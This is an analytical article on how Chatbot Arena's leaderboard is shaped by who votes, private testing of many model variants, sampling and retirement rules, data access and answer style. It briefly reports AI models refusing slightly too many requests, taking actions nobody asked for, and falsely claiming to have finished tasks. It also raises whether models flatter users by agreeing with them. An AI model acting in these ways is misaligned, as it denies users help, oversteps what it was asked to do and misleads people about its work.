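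Age affected the rankings more than politics or ethnicity did. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Some of these differences must be due to chance, because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. But chance should affect all three kinds of group about equally, so the larger effect of age is probably real.

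Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best, and it led in the oldest groups in both countries. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed votes from Arena's self-selected voters, and no other model in the comparison beat Gemini 2.5 Pro head to head there either. Who votes therefore seems to matter less for a clear leader than for the closely matched models below it.

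PRISM shows larger shifts between regions. PaLM 2 fell four places among US participants, Llama 7B fell seven in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. These are striking cases picked from many. Kirk and colleagues also report that random samples of 100 people hardly separated the ten leading models. The regional figures suggest that rankings can move a good deal, but they don't give a reliable order for any one continent.

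Kirk and colleagues also ran their ranking method on Chatbot Arena's data. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than in Chatbot Arena, and some open models, such as Zephyr 7B, did significantly better. These differences can't be attributed to the voters alone, because PRISM's conversations were mostly about values and controversies, its participants were paid, and the researchers told every model to answer in 50 words or fewer.

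PRISM shows that who votes affects which prompts are in the data. Older participants asked more about elections and travel than younger ones, and participants in every other region asked less about abortion than Americans did. A change in who visits an arena would therefore also change what the models have to answer. Even when participants asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists, they disagreed about which answers were good, so different prompts don't explain all of their disagreement.

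The researchers then simulated what happens when one group chooses a single model for everybody. When 100 American men chose, the US sample as a whole tended to rate the chosen model lower than when 100 representative people chose. Choices by 100 white participants suited the whole US sample slightly better than choices by a representative 100, but left non-white participants worse off. The most popular model was the first choice of only 45% of Americans who saw it alongside three others.

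Both studies required participants to give a verdict, so neither has Arena's problem of missing votes. But people who sign up for paid online studies are not typical either, and census weights can't correct for traits the researchers didn't measure. For example, a 60-year-old on Prolific is probably more comfortable with computers than most people of that age.

### Which population does the ranking describe?

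Arena's defenders can reply that a representative sample of people is not the same as a representative sample of uses. Arena's visitors bring their own requests, while paid participants have to think of something to say. In HUMAINE, 71.5% of conversations were requests for information and only 2.4% were for technical help. A company choosing a model for its programmers would learn more from Arena because so many programmers go there. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena made the related point that its data constantly come from new users.

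This is a good argument for letting people choose their own prompts, but it doesn't show that those prompts are typical of how people use AI in general. Chiang and colleagues acknowledged that requests typed into a free chat page may differ from those that models receive inside companies' products or in specialised work. Visitors who come to compare models are also more likely than most people to ask test questions, such as how many r's are in "strawberry".

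The Text Arena ranking can describe only the preferences of people who chose to visit, on the prompts they entered and in the battles they chose to judge, and frequent voters count for more. It also combines battles from several years. A model that Arena retired in 2023 received prompts that were about three-quarters English, and its battles are still in the same calculation as those of models used by a much more varied group of people. Search Arena's users have a different mix of languages and aims, so its ranking describes another population.

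Someone interested in a different population can reweight the votes if the data include the relevant trait. They calculate each model's results separately for each group, then average them using the shares they want. Jung and colleagues built a tool that does this for types of prompt and tried it with ten practitioners. A tutoring company could exclude software development prompts and give more weight to history and science. It could not select teenagers' votes, because the data don't include voters' ages.

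Reweighting also makes results less precise. If 1,000 votes split 80/20 between two groups and the analyst weights the groups equally, the result is only as precise as 640 evenly weighted votes would give. Reweighting also assumes that voters in each group resemble the group's non-voters. Giving Russian prompts more weight gives more influence to the Russian speakers who already use Arena. They may have more in common with American hobbyists than with Russian speakers who don't use it.

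Often nobody knows what the right shares are. Khalaf and colleagues propose choosing a mixture of models instead of a single winner, with each model handling a fixed fraction of requests. They divided Arena's votes into four groups by prompt language and looked for the mixture that did best with the group that liked it least. On the pooled votes, their starting method selected Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. Optimizing for the worst-served language group produced a mixture of four models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.

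## How do the platform's rules about testing and display affect scores?

Arena also affects the scores by choosing which unreleased models voters see, how often each model appears, when to retire a model and which developers receive the prompts. Most of the public evidence on these choices comes from Singh and colleagues' audit, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, and from Arena's reply.

Singh and colleagues combined several data sources covering about 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers. The published battle logs leave out unreleased models, so from January to March 2025 the researchers also ran a script that visited the site about 150 times a day. The script asked the models to identify themselves and recorded the answers. Arena discards such conversations, so these 5,864 battles should not have changed the ranking.

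Eight of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies in the audit, and another worked at the Allen Institute for AI, which also has models on Arena. The authors disclose that the project began after Cohere's researchers noticed that their Aya Expanse model came up less often than proprietary models. Cohere's position gave them a reason to find fault, but also let them run experiments that most outsiders couldn't, because Cohere could enter its own models.

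### Testing many versions and publishing one

When a developer tests unreleased models under code names, Arena reports the scores privately. The developer can therefore enter many versions, release the one that scores best and never reveal the other scores.

With their script, Singh and colleagues found 64 unreleased models that they could trace to ten organisations. Meta had 27, Google ten and Amazon seven, while xAI and Reka had one each and university labs had none. Meta's models appeared in the weeks before it released Llama 4. It had another 16 in Arena's image section. In their abstract for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, they no longer name the company with 27 variants, but they add that it then released one model, which took second place.

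The count of 27 is approximate because it relies on the models' replies about their own identity. Seven of the 27 gave four or fewer identifying replies each, and such replies can be wrong. Arena's own experimental routers, for example, gave replies identifying them as ChatGPT or as a Google model. The count could also be too low, because the researchers could not identify 14 further models and would have missed any tests outside their three months.

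LMArena denied favouring large labs in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any developer could test as many versions as Arena had capacity for, and that large labs test more because they build more. It counted nine pre-release tests for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Cohere had entered several of the nine for the audit. LMArena also pointed out that it had published its rules for unreleased models in March 2024.

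In the same reply, though, Arena promised to state explicitly that every developer may test multiple variants, which suggests the earlier rules hadn't made this clear. Singh and colleagues say they learned of the practice only by asking Arena in November 2024. A small lab that didn't know about the practice would have entered one model, even if Arena would have accepted ten.

### How lucky is the best score?

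Suppose a developer enters ten identical copies of a model whose true score is 1,400. Each copy collects about 1,200 votes, which gives its score a standard error of 10 points. (The standard error is the typical size of the chance error, about half the 95% margin.) The ten scores would typically range from about 1,385 to 1,415. If the developer publishes only the highest, the model looks about 15 points better than it is.

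The expected excess is the standard error multiplied by a number that depends on how many copies compete. For ten copies, that number is 1.54, the average value of the largest of ten random draws from a standard bell curve.

| Identical copies | Multiplier | Excess with 1,000 votes each | Excess with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
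| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

LMArena ran its own simulation based on real Arena data and estimated a gain of about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues calculate 17.7 points for the same case, using an approximation that overstates the answer. The two sides are therefore only a few points apart for identical copies. The choice of 3,000 votes favours LMArena, since its policy lets a model onto the leaderboard with 1,000.

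The public argument was about a much larger number. In the revised version of their paper, Singh and colleagues still give two incompatible figures for the simulated gain from testing variants that differ in quality. The summary of findings gives about 100 points for ten variants, while the main text and appendix give about 50 points for 20. If the scores follow a bell curve, the first figure requires a standard deviation of about 65 points among the variants and the second about 27, so they can't describe the same simulation. The 50-point figure is better supported because it appears with the description of the method. Singh, Nan and colleagues give no simulated gain in their conference slides.

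LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily and could have produced any gain they liked. That objection still applies to the 50-point figure.

Singh and colleagues also ran a live test in March 2025, entering two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model that handles images, without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped (it gave the lower score as 1,054). LMArena was right that the gap is ordinary noise. With margins of about 21 points each, two identical models would score at least 17 points apart roughly a quarter of the time. But a developer can exploit that noise by publishing only the higher score.

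### What fresh votes correct

The excess shrinks as new votes arrive, because there is no reason for the new votes to be lucky too. If Arena keeps the test votes in the calculation, then

remaining excess = original excess × test votes / all votes

The copy that scored 1,415 on 1,200 votes would fall to about 1,408 after 1,200 new votes and to between 1,401 and 1,402 after 10,800 new votes. If Arena dropped the test votes and started again, the bias would disappear immediately, but the score would be less precise at first. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) say private testing is harmless on the condition that the public ranking uses only votes Arena collects after the release.

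LMArena is therefore right that the bias from lucky scores disappears with time, but the bias is largest on launch day, when developers announce their rank and journalists report it.

### Choosing among different versions

Real variants are rarely identical. Suppose the true scores of ten versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each measured score again has a standard error of 10. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²) = 22.4 points, so the highest will be about 34.4 points above the average. Luck accounts for 10² / (20² + 10²) = 20% of this lead, or 6.9 points. The other 27.5 points reflect a real preference among voters and will remain when new votes are collected.

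Singh and colleagues call the whole gain a selection bias and note that part of it remains no matter how many votes are collected. Arena replies in a short technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that helping developers find their best model "is part of a benchmark's job". Arena has the better argument here, because if one version really does win more battles, its high score is accurate.

Cohere's second experiment seems to be an example of this. Cohere entered two versions of Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well enough in its own tests to be candidates for release. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine other models scored between them. Two equally good models would differ by that much only about 3% of the time, so voters probably preferred the higher-scoring version.

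Private testing is still unfair because a developer who knows about it can release the version that Arena's voters like best, while a competitor who doesn't has to guess. Singh and colleagues simulate two families of models and show that the one with the lower average can come out ahead this way. The resulting ranking would be accurate for the two released models, but a poor guide to which company generally builds better models. It also matters why voters preferred the winning version, which could have better reasoning or just a friendlier tone.

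### Would publishing every score help?

Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish the score of every version it tests, which would let readers see how many attempts lay behind a result. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) shows how readers could use that number. Normally, a lead of 1.64 standard errors is enough to conclude, with a 5% risk of error, that one particular model is better than another. If the developer picked the model from 27 independent attempts, the lead has to be about 2.9 standard errors for the same risk of error.

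Similar models tend to make the same mistakes, so 27 related versions may count as fewer than 27 independent attempts. In Yang and Chen's examples they count as 5 to 19, which lowers the necessary lead to between 2.3 and 2.8 standard errors. These examples assume a benchmark with fixed questions, where two identical models that answer consistently would get the same score and a developer would gain nothing by entering both. On Arena, identical copies face different prompts and voters, so their scores can differ, as Cohere's 17-point gap illustrates. Similarity therefore probably reduces the number of independent attempts by less on Arena.

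Disclosure alone would not remove the incentive to enter many copies. Hays and colleagues study developers who list all their copies publicly and care only about their highest rank. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one developer enters ten copies of its model, its chance rises to 10/19, or 53%.

To estimate this effect, Hays and colleagues treated Arena's scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths, added up to five copies of each model in turn and simulated new votes. Adding just one copy moved some models up by seven places or more. The gains were larger in categories with few votes per pair, such as coding. A little luck can move a model this far because the scores are close together. The top model's win rate against the twentieth was only 58%.

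Their remedy is to make each developer rank its own models in advance. Arena would then cap each model's score at the lowest score among the models its developer ranked above it. Suppose a developer enters two copies of a model and ranks the first higher. If the first scores 1,490 and the second 1,505, Arena lowers the second to 1,490. The second copy can no longer raise the developer's best result, so the developer has little reason to enter it. Arena would not need to detect which models are copies.

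But a developer may not know which of its models is better, and a wrong guess could lower a good model's score. Hays and colleagues therefore suggest ignoring the developer's ranking when the two models' confidence intervals don't overlap.

### How often each model appears

Arena gives each model a sampling weight that determines how often voters see it. On 28 February 2025, OpenAI's new GPT-4.5 appeared in 34 of the 100 battles that Singh and colleagues sampled. Four weeks earlier, an unreleased Google model had appeared in 52 of 152 battles (34%). The highest daily share was 22% for xAI and 18% for Meta, but 3.4% for the Allen Institute and 3.3% for Reka.

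These are each developer's highest figures on any day. Google had about 25 models in the sample and Reka had one, so Google had many more chances of an unusually high figure. But chance can't explain a tenfold difference. If 60 models were live and Arena drew them equally often, each would appear in 3.3% of battles. Reka's model was getting about that share, while the leading labs' models were getting several times as much.

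Unequal weights don't by themselves raise a model's score, since Arena corrects for them when it fits the Bradley–Terry model. They affect how precise the score is and how soon it appears. With ten times as many votes, a model's margin of error is about a third as wide. If Arena collected 10,000 votes a day, a model that appeared in 34% of battles would reach the 1,000-vote minimum in about seven hours, while a model that appeared in 3.3% would need three days.

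LMArena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. Singh and colleagues would prefer the adaptive rule that Arena's founders proposed in 2024, which shows pairs more often when their results are still uncertain. That rule would also have given GPT-4.5 many battles in its first days, when it had few votes, but it would not keep showing established leaders more often when they already had tens of thousands of votes.

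Unreleased models also take battles away from public ones. Under its current policy, Arena includes at least one public model in every battle and reserves at least 20% of battles for public models alone. Unreleased models can therefore appear in up to 80% of battles and write up to 40% of all the answers that visitors read.

### Retired models

Arena can't keep every old model in battles, because developers shut some down and voters would waste time on weak ones. Singh and colleagues mainly object to how Arena chose and announced retirements. Between 3 March and 23 April 2025, 205 of the 243 public models took part in almost no battles, but Arena's public code listed only 47 as retired.

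Arena retired 80% of proprietary models, 88% of open-weight models (which anyone can download, though often under a restrictive licence) and 89% of fully open-source ones. The difference is fairly small, and the percentages don't account for how old or weak the models were. Arena's rule at the time allowed it to retire a model after 3,000 votes if its maker had released two newer ones "and/or" more than three companies offered a better model at the same price or less. Singh and colleagues point out that nobody outside Arena could check this rule, particularly since Arena offered many of the models free.

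After a model is retired, its results stay fixed while the prompts change. Singh and colleagues simulate this with four invented models and two types of task. Model D beats model B in 10% of battles on the first task and 80% on the second. Over an equal mix of both tasks, D would win 45% of battles and trail B by 35 points. If Arena retired D while most prompts were still of the first type, D's win rate against B would be close to 10%, and it would trail by about 380 points. In the full simulation, retiring D also changed the order of the other three models, because the Bradley–Terry model uses D's results to estimate their strength.

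The researchers chose extreme win rates to make the effect visible, and few real pairs of models are likely to reverse so completely between tasks. The simulation shows that retiring models can distort a ranking, but not how much it has distorted Arena's. A second simulation has the same limit. In it, seven models have too few opponents in common and four end up in the wrong order, but Singh and colleagues don't show that Arena's own battles ever became so sparse.

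### Who receives the prompts

A developer that runs its own model for Arena sees every visitor prompt the model receives in battles. If another company hosted the model, as is common for open models, the developer had to ask Arena for data. Under the policy at the time, it could receive 20% of the battles involving its models. Entering more versions also brings in more prompts. When Cohere went from one test version to three, its share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

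Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of all the data and Google's 19.2%. They put the share for all proprietary models at 61.4%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models and 8.9% for 41 fully open-source models. LMArena objected that open models made up 40.9% of its battles and that the researchers had implied a figure of 8.8% by leaving out open-weight models such as Llama. With open-weight models included, the researchers' total for open models is 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

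The gap between proprietary and open models is also smaller per model than in total. If the remaining 119 models in the audit were all proprietary, each received about 0.52% of the data on average, compared with 0.36% for an open-weight model and 0.22% for a fully open-source one. The advantage goes mostly to companies that enter many models and have them shown often on Arena.

To find out whether the data help, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) three versions of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. All three received the same amount of training, but Arena conversations made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples. Each version answered 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, a fixed set of difficult English requests that Arena's team selected from those visitors had submitted. GPT-4o compared the answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

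| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, the 112% relative gain reported in the paper's abstract. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that training on Arena data improves a model's performance on Arena without making it better in general.

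LMArena answered that the experiment is not reliable evidence of gains on Arena itself, because Arena-Hard is a static test of 500 questions with an AI judge and no human votes. This is a fair caveat to the 112% figure. But Arena's own team built Arena-Hard to predict Arena's ranking, and Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between the two, so such a large improvement on Arena-Hard would probably bring some improvement on Arena. The size of that gain is harder to predict, since the correlation comes from ordinary models and may not hold for one trained on Arena conversations.

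The stronger claim, that the model merely overfitted, needs more evidence. MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions, so it wouldn't detect an improvement in writing helpful answers. A better comparison would include a fourth version trained on the same amount of ordinary chat from another source. If that version did as well on Arena-Hard, the benefit would come from training on chat in general rather than on Arena's data in particular.

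Arena doesn't regard the advantage as a problem. Its team wrote on X, in a statement quoted by The Decoder, that if testing and data help developers "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". This argument is reasonable if Arena's voters want what other users want, but it doesn't address the complaint that some developers get far more of the data than others, even though volunteers supply all of it.

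### The rules in 2026

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy dated 30 April 2026, states that all developers may test multiple versions of a model before release. Another version of the policy, which appears to be later, keeps most of its rules. Arena has adopted some of the changes that Singh and colleagues asked for, but not the most important ones.

| Request from Singh and colleagues | Arena's policy in 2026 |
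|---|---|
| Publish the score of every version tested | No. Arena tells the developer the score and removes the model |
| Limit the number of versions, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit, only Arena's capacity |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
| Sample pairs to reduce uncertainty | Roughly equal chances for public models, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | Yes, for models retired from battles |

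Arena now marks the score of any privately tested model as preliminary until the model has enough fresh votes. In its 2025 reply, LMArena planned to do this only when a developer tested more than ten models in parallel, and to remove the label after 2,000 fresh votes. In the example with ten copies, that many votes would cut the excess from 15 points to about 6. The current rule covers more models but doesn't specify how many fresh votes are enough or whether the test votes stay in the final score.

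A developer may withdraw an unreleased model during testing but can't stop the test of a public one. To get a leaderboard score before the official release, the developer must confirm in writing that the tested and public versions are identical, make the model public within two weeks and keep it available for at least 30 days. Arena removes the score if the public version differs from the tested one. The two versions of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick differed in 2025, before these rules existed.

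Arena has replaced its old thresholds for retiring models with example reasons, such as a newer model in the same series or several cheaper and better competitors, and it reserves the right to decide. Outsiders can now see which models Arena has retired, but they still can't check whether it applied a consistent standard. Arena continues to share conversations from private tests with the developers, so developers that test more versions still get more data.

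### Selling evaluations to the companies it ranks

Constantin reports that annualised revenue from Arena's paid evaluation service rose from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million in June 2026, and that customers pay based on usage. Arena's chief executive said it competes for the same money as companies that sell human feedback for training models.

Some of Arena's customers are the developers it ranks. Credit-rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest when they take fees from the companies whose bonds they rate. None of the evidence here shows that a payment has changed an Arena score. The more realistic worry is that the conflict could influence Arena's rules. Large labs, which test the most and are likely to be valuable customers, would most dislike a strict limit on private tests or equal access to prompts.

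Arena also has a commercial reason to be strict, because a leaderboard nobody trusted would be worth little to developers. But readers can't easily tell how strict it is, because they don't see how many versions a developer tested and can't recalculate the current ranking.

The conflict now extends beyond the preference rankings. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Arena said the world needed a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe in real use, and that it was starting to take on this role. Arena had added a ranking of how often models take actions nobody asked for, attribute facts to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary results, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth.

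## Do voters reward better answers or more attractive ones?

A tenant comparing two emails to the landlord could prefer one for many reasons, all of which produce the same vote. The email may be more likely to get the boiler fixed, or it may state the legal deadline for repairs correctly. It may also have a neat list of dates, sound friendlier, or agree that the landlord has behaved badly.

LMArena told new members in a 2025 introduction that developers learn from votes which phrasing sounds more helpful and which tone feels more human, and that the leaderboard shows which models people "genuinely prefer". It has never presented votes as a measure of correctness alone. Buyers and journalists still read the ranking as a measure of quality, so it matters how often people prefer the better answer.

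### Do experts agree with voters?

The Berkeley graduate students working for Chiang and colleagues re-judged battles between GPT-4 Turbo and one of two weaker models. Judging from the percentages, there were probably 160 battles for each pair.

| GPT-4 Turbo's opponent | Voters agreed with expert 1 | Voters agreed with expert 2 | The experts agreed with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
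| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

Chiang and colleagues conclude that the votes are of decent quality, but these agreement rates make the votes look better than they are. GPT-4 Turbo was much stronger than both opponents, and two people who usually pick the same model will usually agree. Against Llama 2 13B, voters chose GPT-4 Turbo 81.2% of the time and the first expert chose it 89.4%. If they had picked at random at those rates, they would have agreed in 0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106 = 75% of battles, slightly more than they actually did. The two experts would have agreed with each other in 79% of battles by chance, and they actually agreed in 90%.

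The votes look better in the battles against GPT-3.5 Turbo, where voters agreed with the experts 7 and 12 percentage points more often than chance would predict. (These calculations assume that every verdict named a winner. If some were ties, chance agreement would be lower.)

Voters and experts agreed on which model was stronger. On Arena's scale, the votes imply a lead of about 250 points for GPT-4 Turbo over Llama 2 13B, while the experts' verdicts imply 330 and 370. Careless votes seem to have narrowed the gap without reversing it. We can't tell from this test whether voters can correctly order two closely matched models, which is what people comparing models at the top of the leaderboard want to know.

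A voter who disagrees with an expert isn't necessarily wrong, because the experts also disagreed with each other and hadn't written the prompts. But an expert who looks up the repair deadline and finds that one email to the landlord misstates it has found a real mistake. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the additional disagreement between voters and experts to voters overlooking factual errors like this one or choosing badly.

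### Can voters spot a wrong answer?

Mathematics is a good subject for testing this because many questions have one correct answer. Jung and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to pick out 2,773 prompts with a definite answer from the 8,035 mathematics prompts in the 140k preference set. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash then graded the answers, and the researchers kept the 2,143 battles on which the two models' grades matched.

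In 23% of these battles, one answer was right and the other wrong, and voters picked the right one in 74% of those cases. Some of the remaining 26% may have been ties. Voters tended to go wrong on complex formulas and precise calculations, such as discounts, taxes and square roots. They may do worse than this on mathematics in general, since the 630 battles that the researchers dropped were probably harder to mark.

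In another 67% of the battles both answers were correct, and voters still picked a winner in 56% of those. That is about 800 votes between two correct answers, against about 365 for a correct answer over an incorrect one, so even in mathematics most of these votes must have depended on something other than the final answer. This share should grow as models improve and more battles have two correct answers.

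Voters can have a good reason to prefer one of two correct answers, because one may explain the method better. Jung and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to label the style of the answers in these battles, and it labelled 50% of the winning answers as concise, 48% as elaborating beyond the minimum and 39% as richly structured. Voters apparently don't all prefer the same style, although these figures would be more informative alongside those for the losing answers. MiniMax-M1's rankings in mathematics were fairly close, at first by votes and fourth by accuracy, though it was only 19th overall.

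Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, tested judges more directly by giving crowd workers, experts and language models answers with deliberate flaws. The judges rated answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Noticing that an answer is short takes less effort than looking up a date to see whether it is false, and this is also true for Arena's unpaid voters.

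### How style control works

In 2024, Arena's users wondered why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control to find out how much presentation affected these rankings. The method controls for an answer's length in tokens and its numbers of headers, bold phrases and list items.

For each battle, LMSYS first calculates the relative difference between the two answers on each feature:

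relative difference = (A's value − B's value) / (A's value + B's value)

If answer A has 40 tokens and answer B has 20, the difference divided by the total is 20/60 = 0.33. If A has 520 and B has 500, it is 20/1,020 = 0.02. The gap is 20 tokens in both cases, but readers would notice it only in the first.

LMSYS then rescales each feature so that one unit is one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between battles. This puts length and formatting on the same scale. Finally, it adds the rescaled differences, z₁ to z₄, to the Bradley–Terry formula:

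P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄))

The regression fits the models' scores, a and b, together with the style coefficients, g₁ to g₄. When two answers have the same style, the style terms are zero and the prediction depends only on the models' scores. The scores therefore estimate how often each model would win if its answers had the same style as its opponents'.

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
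|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length matters far more than formatting. The length coefficient of 0.249 is worth 43 points on Arena's scale, so an answer that is one standard deviation longer should win about 56% of the time against an answer from an equally good model. A one-standard-deviation increase in list items is worth only 5 points. Without length in the regression, lists appear to be worth 19 points, because long answers tend to contain more lists and the estimate for lists then includes some of the effect of length.

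Controlling for all four features changed the rankings as follows. Arena gave tied models the same rank, so several started in sixth place.

| Model | Rank on all prompts | Rank on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

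The users' suspicions were largely right. The two small models fell and the Claude models rose, while the leader stayed first. Claude 3 Opus gained more from adjusting for formatting, which alone would have put it eighth, than from adjusting for length, which alone would have put it 14th. LMSYS also wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but it kept the same place in the ranking for all prompts and gained one place in the ranking for hard prompts.

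### What the adjustment can remove

Style control is an imperfect correction because an answer's extra length often comes from content the user needs. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning problem, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. If voters choose that answer because it is right, their votes still increase the length coefficient. The adjustment takes about 43 points from a model whose answers are typically one standard deviation longer than its opponents', whether the extra words are reasoning or padding.

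The regression gives each model its own score, so the length coefficient depends on whether a given model wins more often when its answer is unusually long compared with its opponent's, not simply on whether better models write more. But the length of a model's answers also varies for reasons that affect their quality, so the coefficient may still partly reflect quality.

Refusals, for example, are usually short, so when voters reject one, the style-control regression attributes part of the loss to its length, although the real problem is that the model didn't help. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examines battles between GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o mini had a distinctive style full of lists and line breaks, but Claude also refused slightly too many requests. Some of Claude's rise under style control may therefore have come from discounting losses caused by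 its refusals.

The data company Scale AI found a similar problem in its own arena, a chat application that occasionally asks users to compare an answer from the model they are using with one from another model, without showing which is which. According to the company's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Adjusting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth.

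Scale AI also adjusted for loading time and found, surprisingly, that users preferred slower answers. Scale AI suggests that people may take a longer wait as a sign of more careful thought. This adjustment alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking, which works through a problem before answering, from second place to seventh, though with all three of Scale AI's adjustments it fell only to third. But in Scale AI's data, extended thinking made answers to difficult prompts both slower and better, so adjusting for slowness can also remove some of the improvement.

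The case for adjusting for formatting is clearer. Some OpenAI models often returned plain text through the connection Scale AI used, and voters marked them down for it. The adjustment moved OpenAI's o3 from ninth to fifth. A developer could add headings to o3's answers without changing its reasoning, so most of that handicap probably had little to do with their quality.

Observational data can't fully separate these effects. A better test would be to randomly assign voters short or long versions of the same facts and arguments, or versions with or without headings. LMSYS said in 2024 that it wanted to run such randomised trials. Without them, the most useful check is to compare a model's rank with and without style control. If it leads on both, the length and formatting of its answers are unlikely to be the reason. If its lead disappears under style control, it could have been winning with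 either padding or more thorough answers, and we can't tell which from the ranking.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. A different version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, entered Arena's leaderboard in second place with a score of 1,417. Meta's announcement described it as an experimental chat version, but many readers took the score as a result for the model they could download.

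After complaints, LMArena responded in a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2025) on his blog on 8 April. LMArena described the experimental version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. It added that Meta's interpretation of the rules did not match what LMArena expected from developers.

LMArena published results from more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, with a public viewer for reading the conversations. It also added the downloadable version to Arena, where that version ranked about 32nd, and said it was updating its policies to make evaluations fair and reproducible. The 2026 rules on early scores require the tested and public versions to match.

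People preferred the experimental version's answers, and nothing suggests that their votes were fake. The score was accurate for that version, but users could learn little from it about the model they could download.

The difference between second and 32nd place shows how much a developer can gain by tuning a model for voters, especially after testing about 27 private variants, as Meta did. But the gain may not have come entirely from a more attractive style. Meta didn't fully explain how the two versions differed, and some of the changes may have made the experimental one more helpful. The public version of Llama 4 Maverick also did poorly in Scale AI's ranking that September, where it tied for 12th out of 13 models, though many of its competitors were newer.

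### Do voters prefer a cheerful tone?

The four style features don't include tone. Later in April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added it to style control. They counted emojis and had Gemini 2.0 Flash label the tone of each model's side of the conversation on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive.

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time and negative ones 65% of the time. The researchers think very negative answers do well because some users ask for abuse, for example by typing "Roast me", and are disappointed by milder answers.

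These win rates probably exaggerate the effect of tone, because they don't account for which models wrote the answers. If the strongest models are also the most cheerful, cheerful answers will win often even if nobody cares about cheerfulness. The regression does account for the models, and there the effects look much smaller:

| Feature | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 |
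| Positive tone | 0.015 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 |
| Emojis | −0.004 |

Length is still by far the strongest influence on votes, and emojis make almost no difference once the regression includes tone and formatting. Adjusting for style and tone together changed the ranking noticeably. The experimental Llama 4 Maverick and xAI's Grok 3 dropped, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is less effusive, rose. So style and tone explain at least part of the experimental Maverick's success.

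Tone calls for the same caution as length, because positive answers may simply be better ones, as Chen, Chiang and colleagues acknowledge. A dismissive answer may also be unhelpful, and a nervous student may need an encouraging tone.

### Do voters prefer to be agreed with?

A positive tone isn't the same as flattery, since a model can cheerfully tell users they are wrong or soberly endorse their mistakes. Gemini labelled tone under instructions to ignore the user's messages, so its labels can't show whether an answer agreed with the user.

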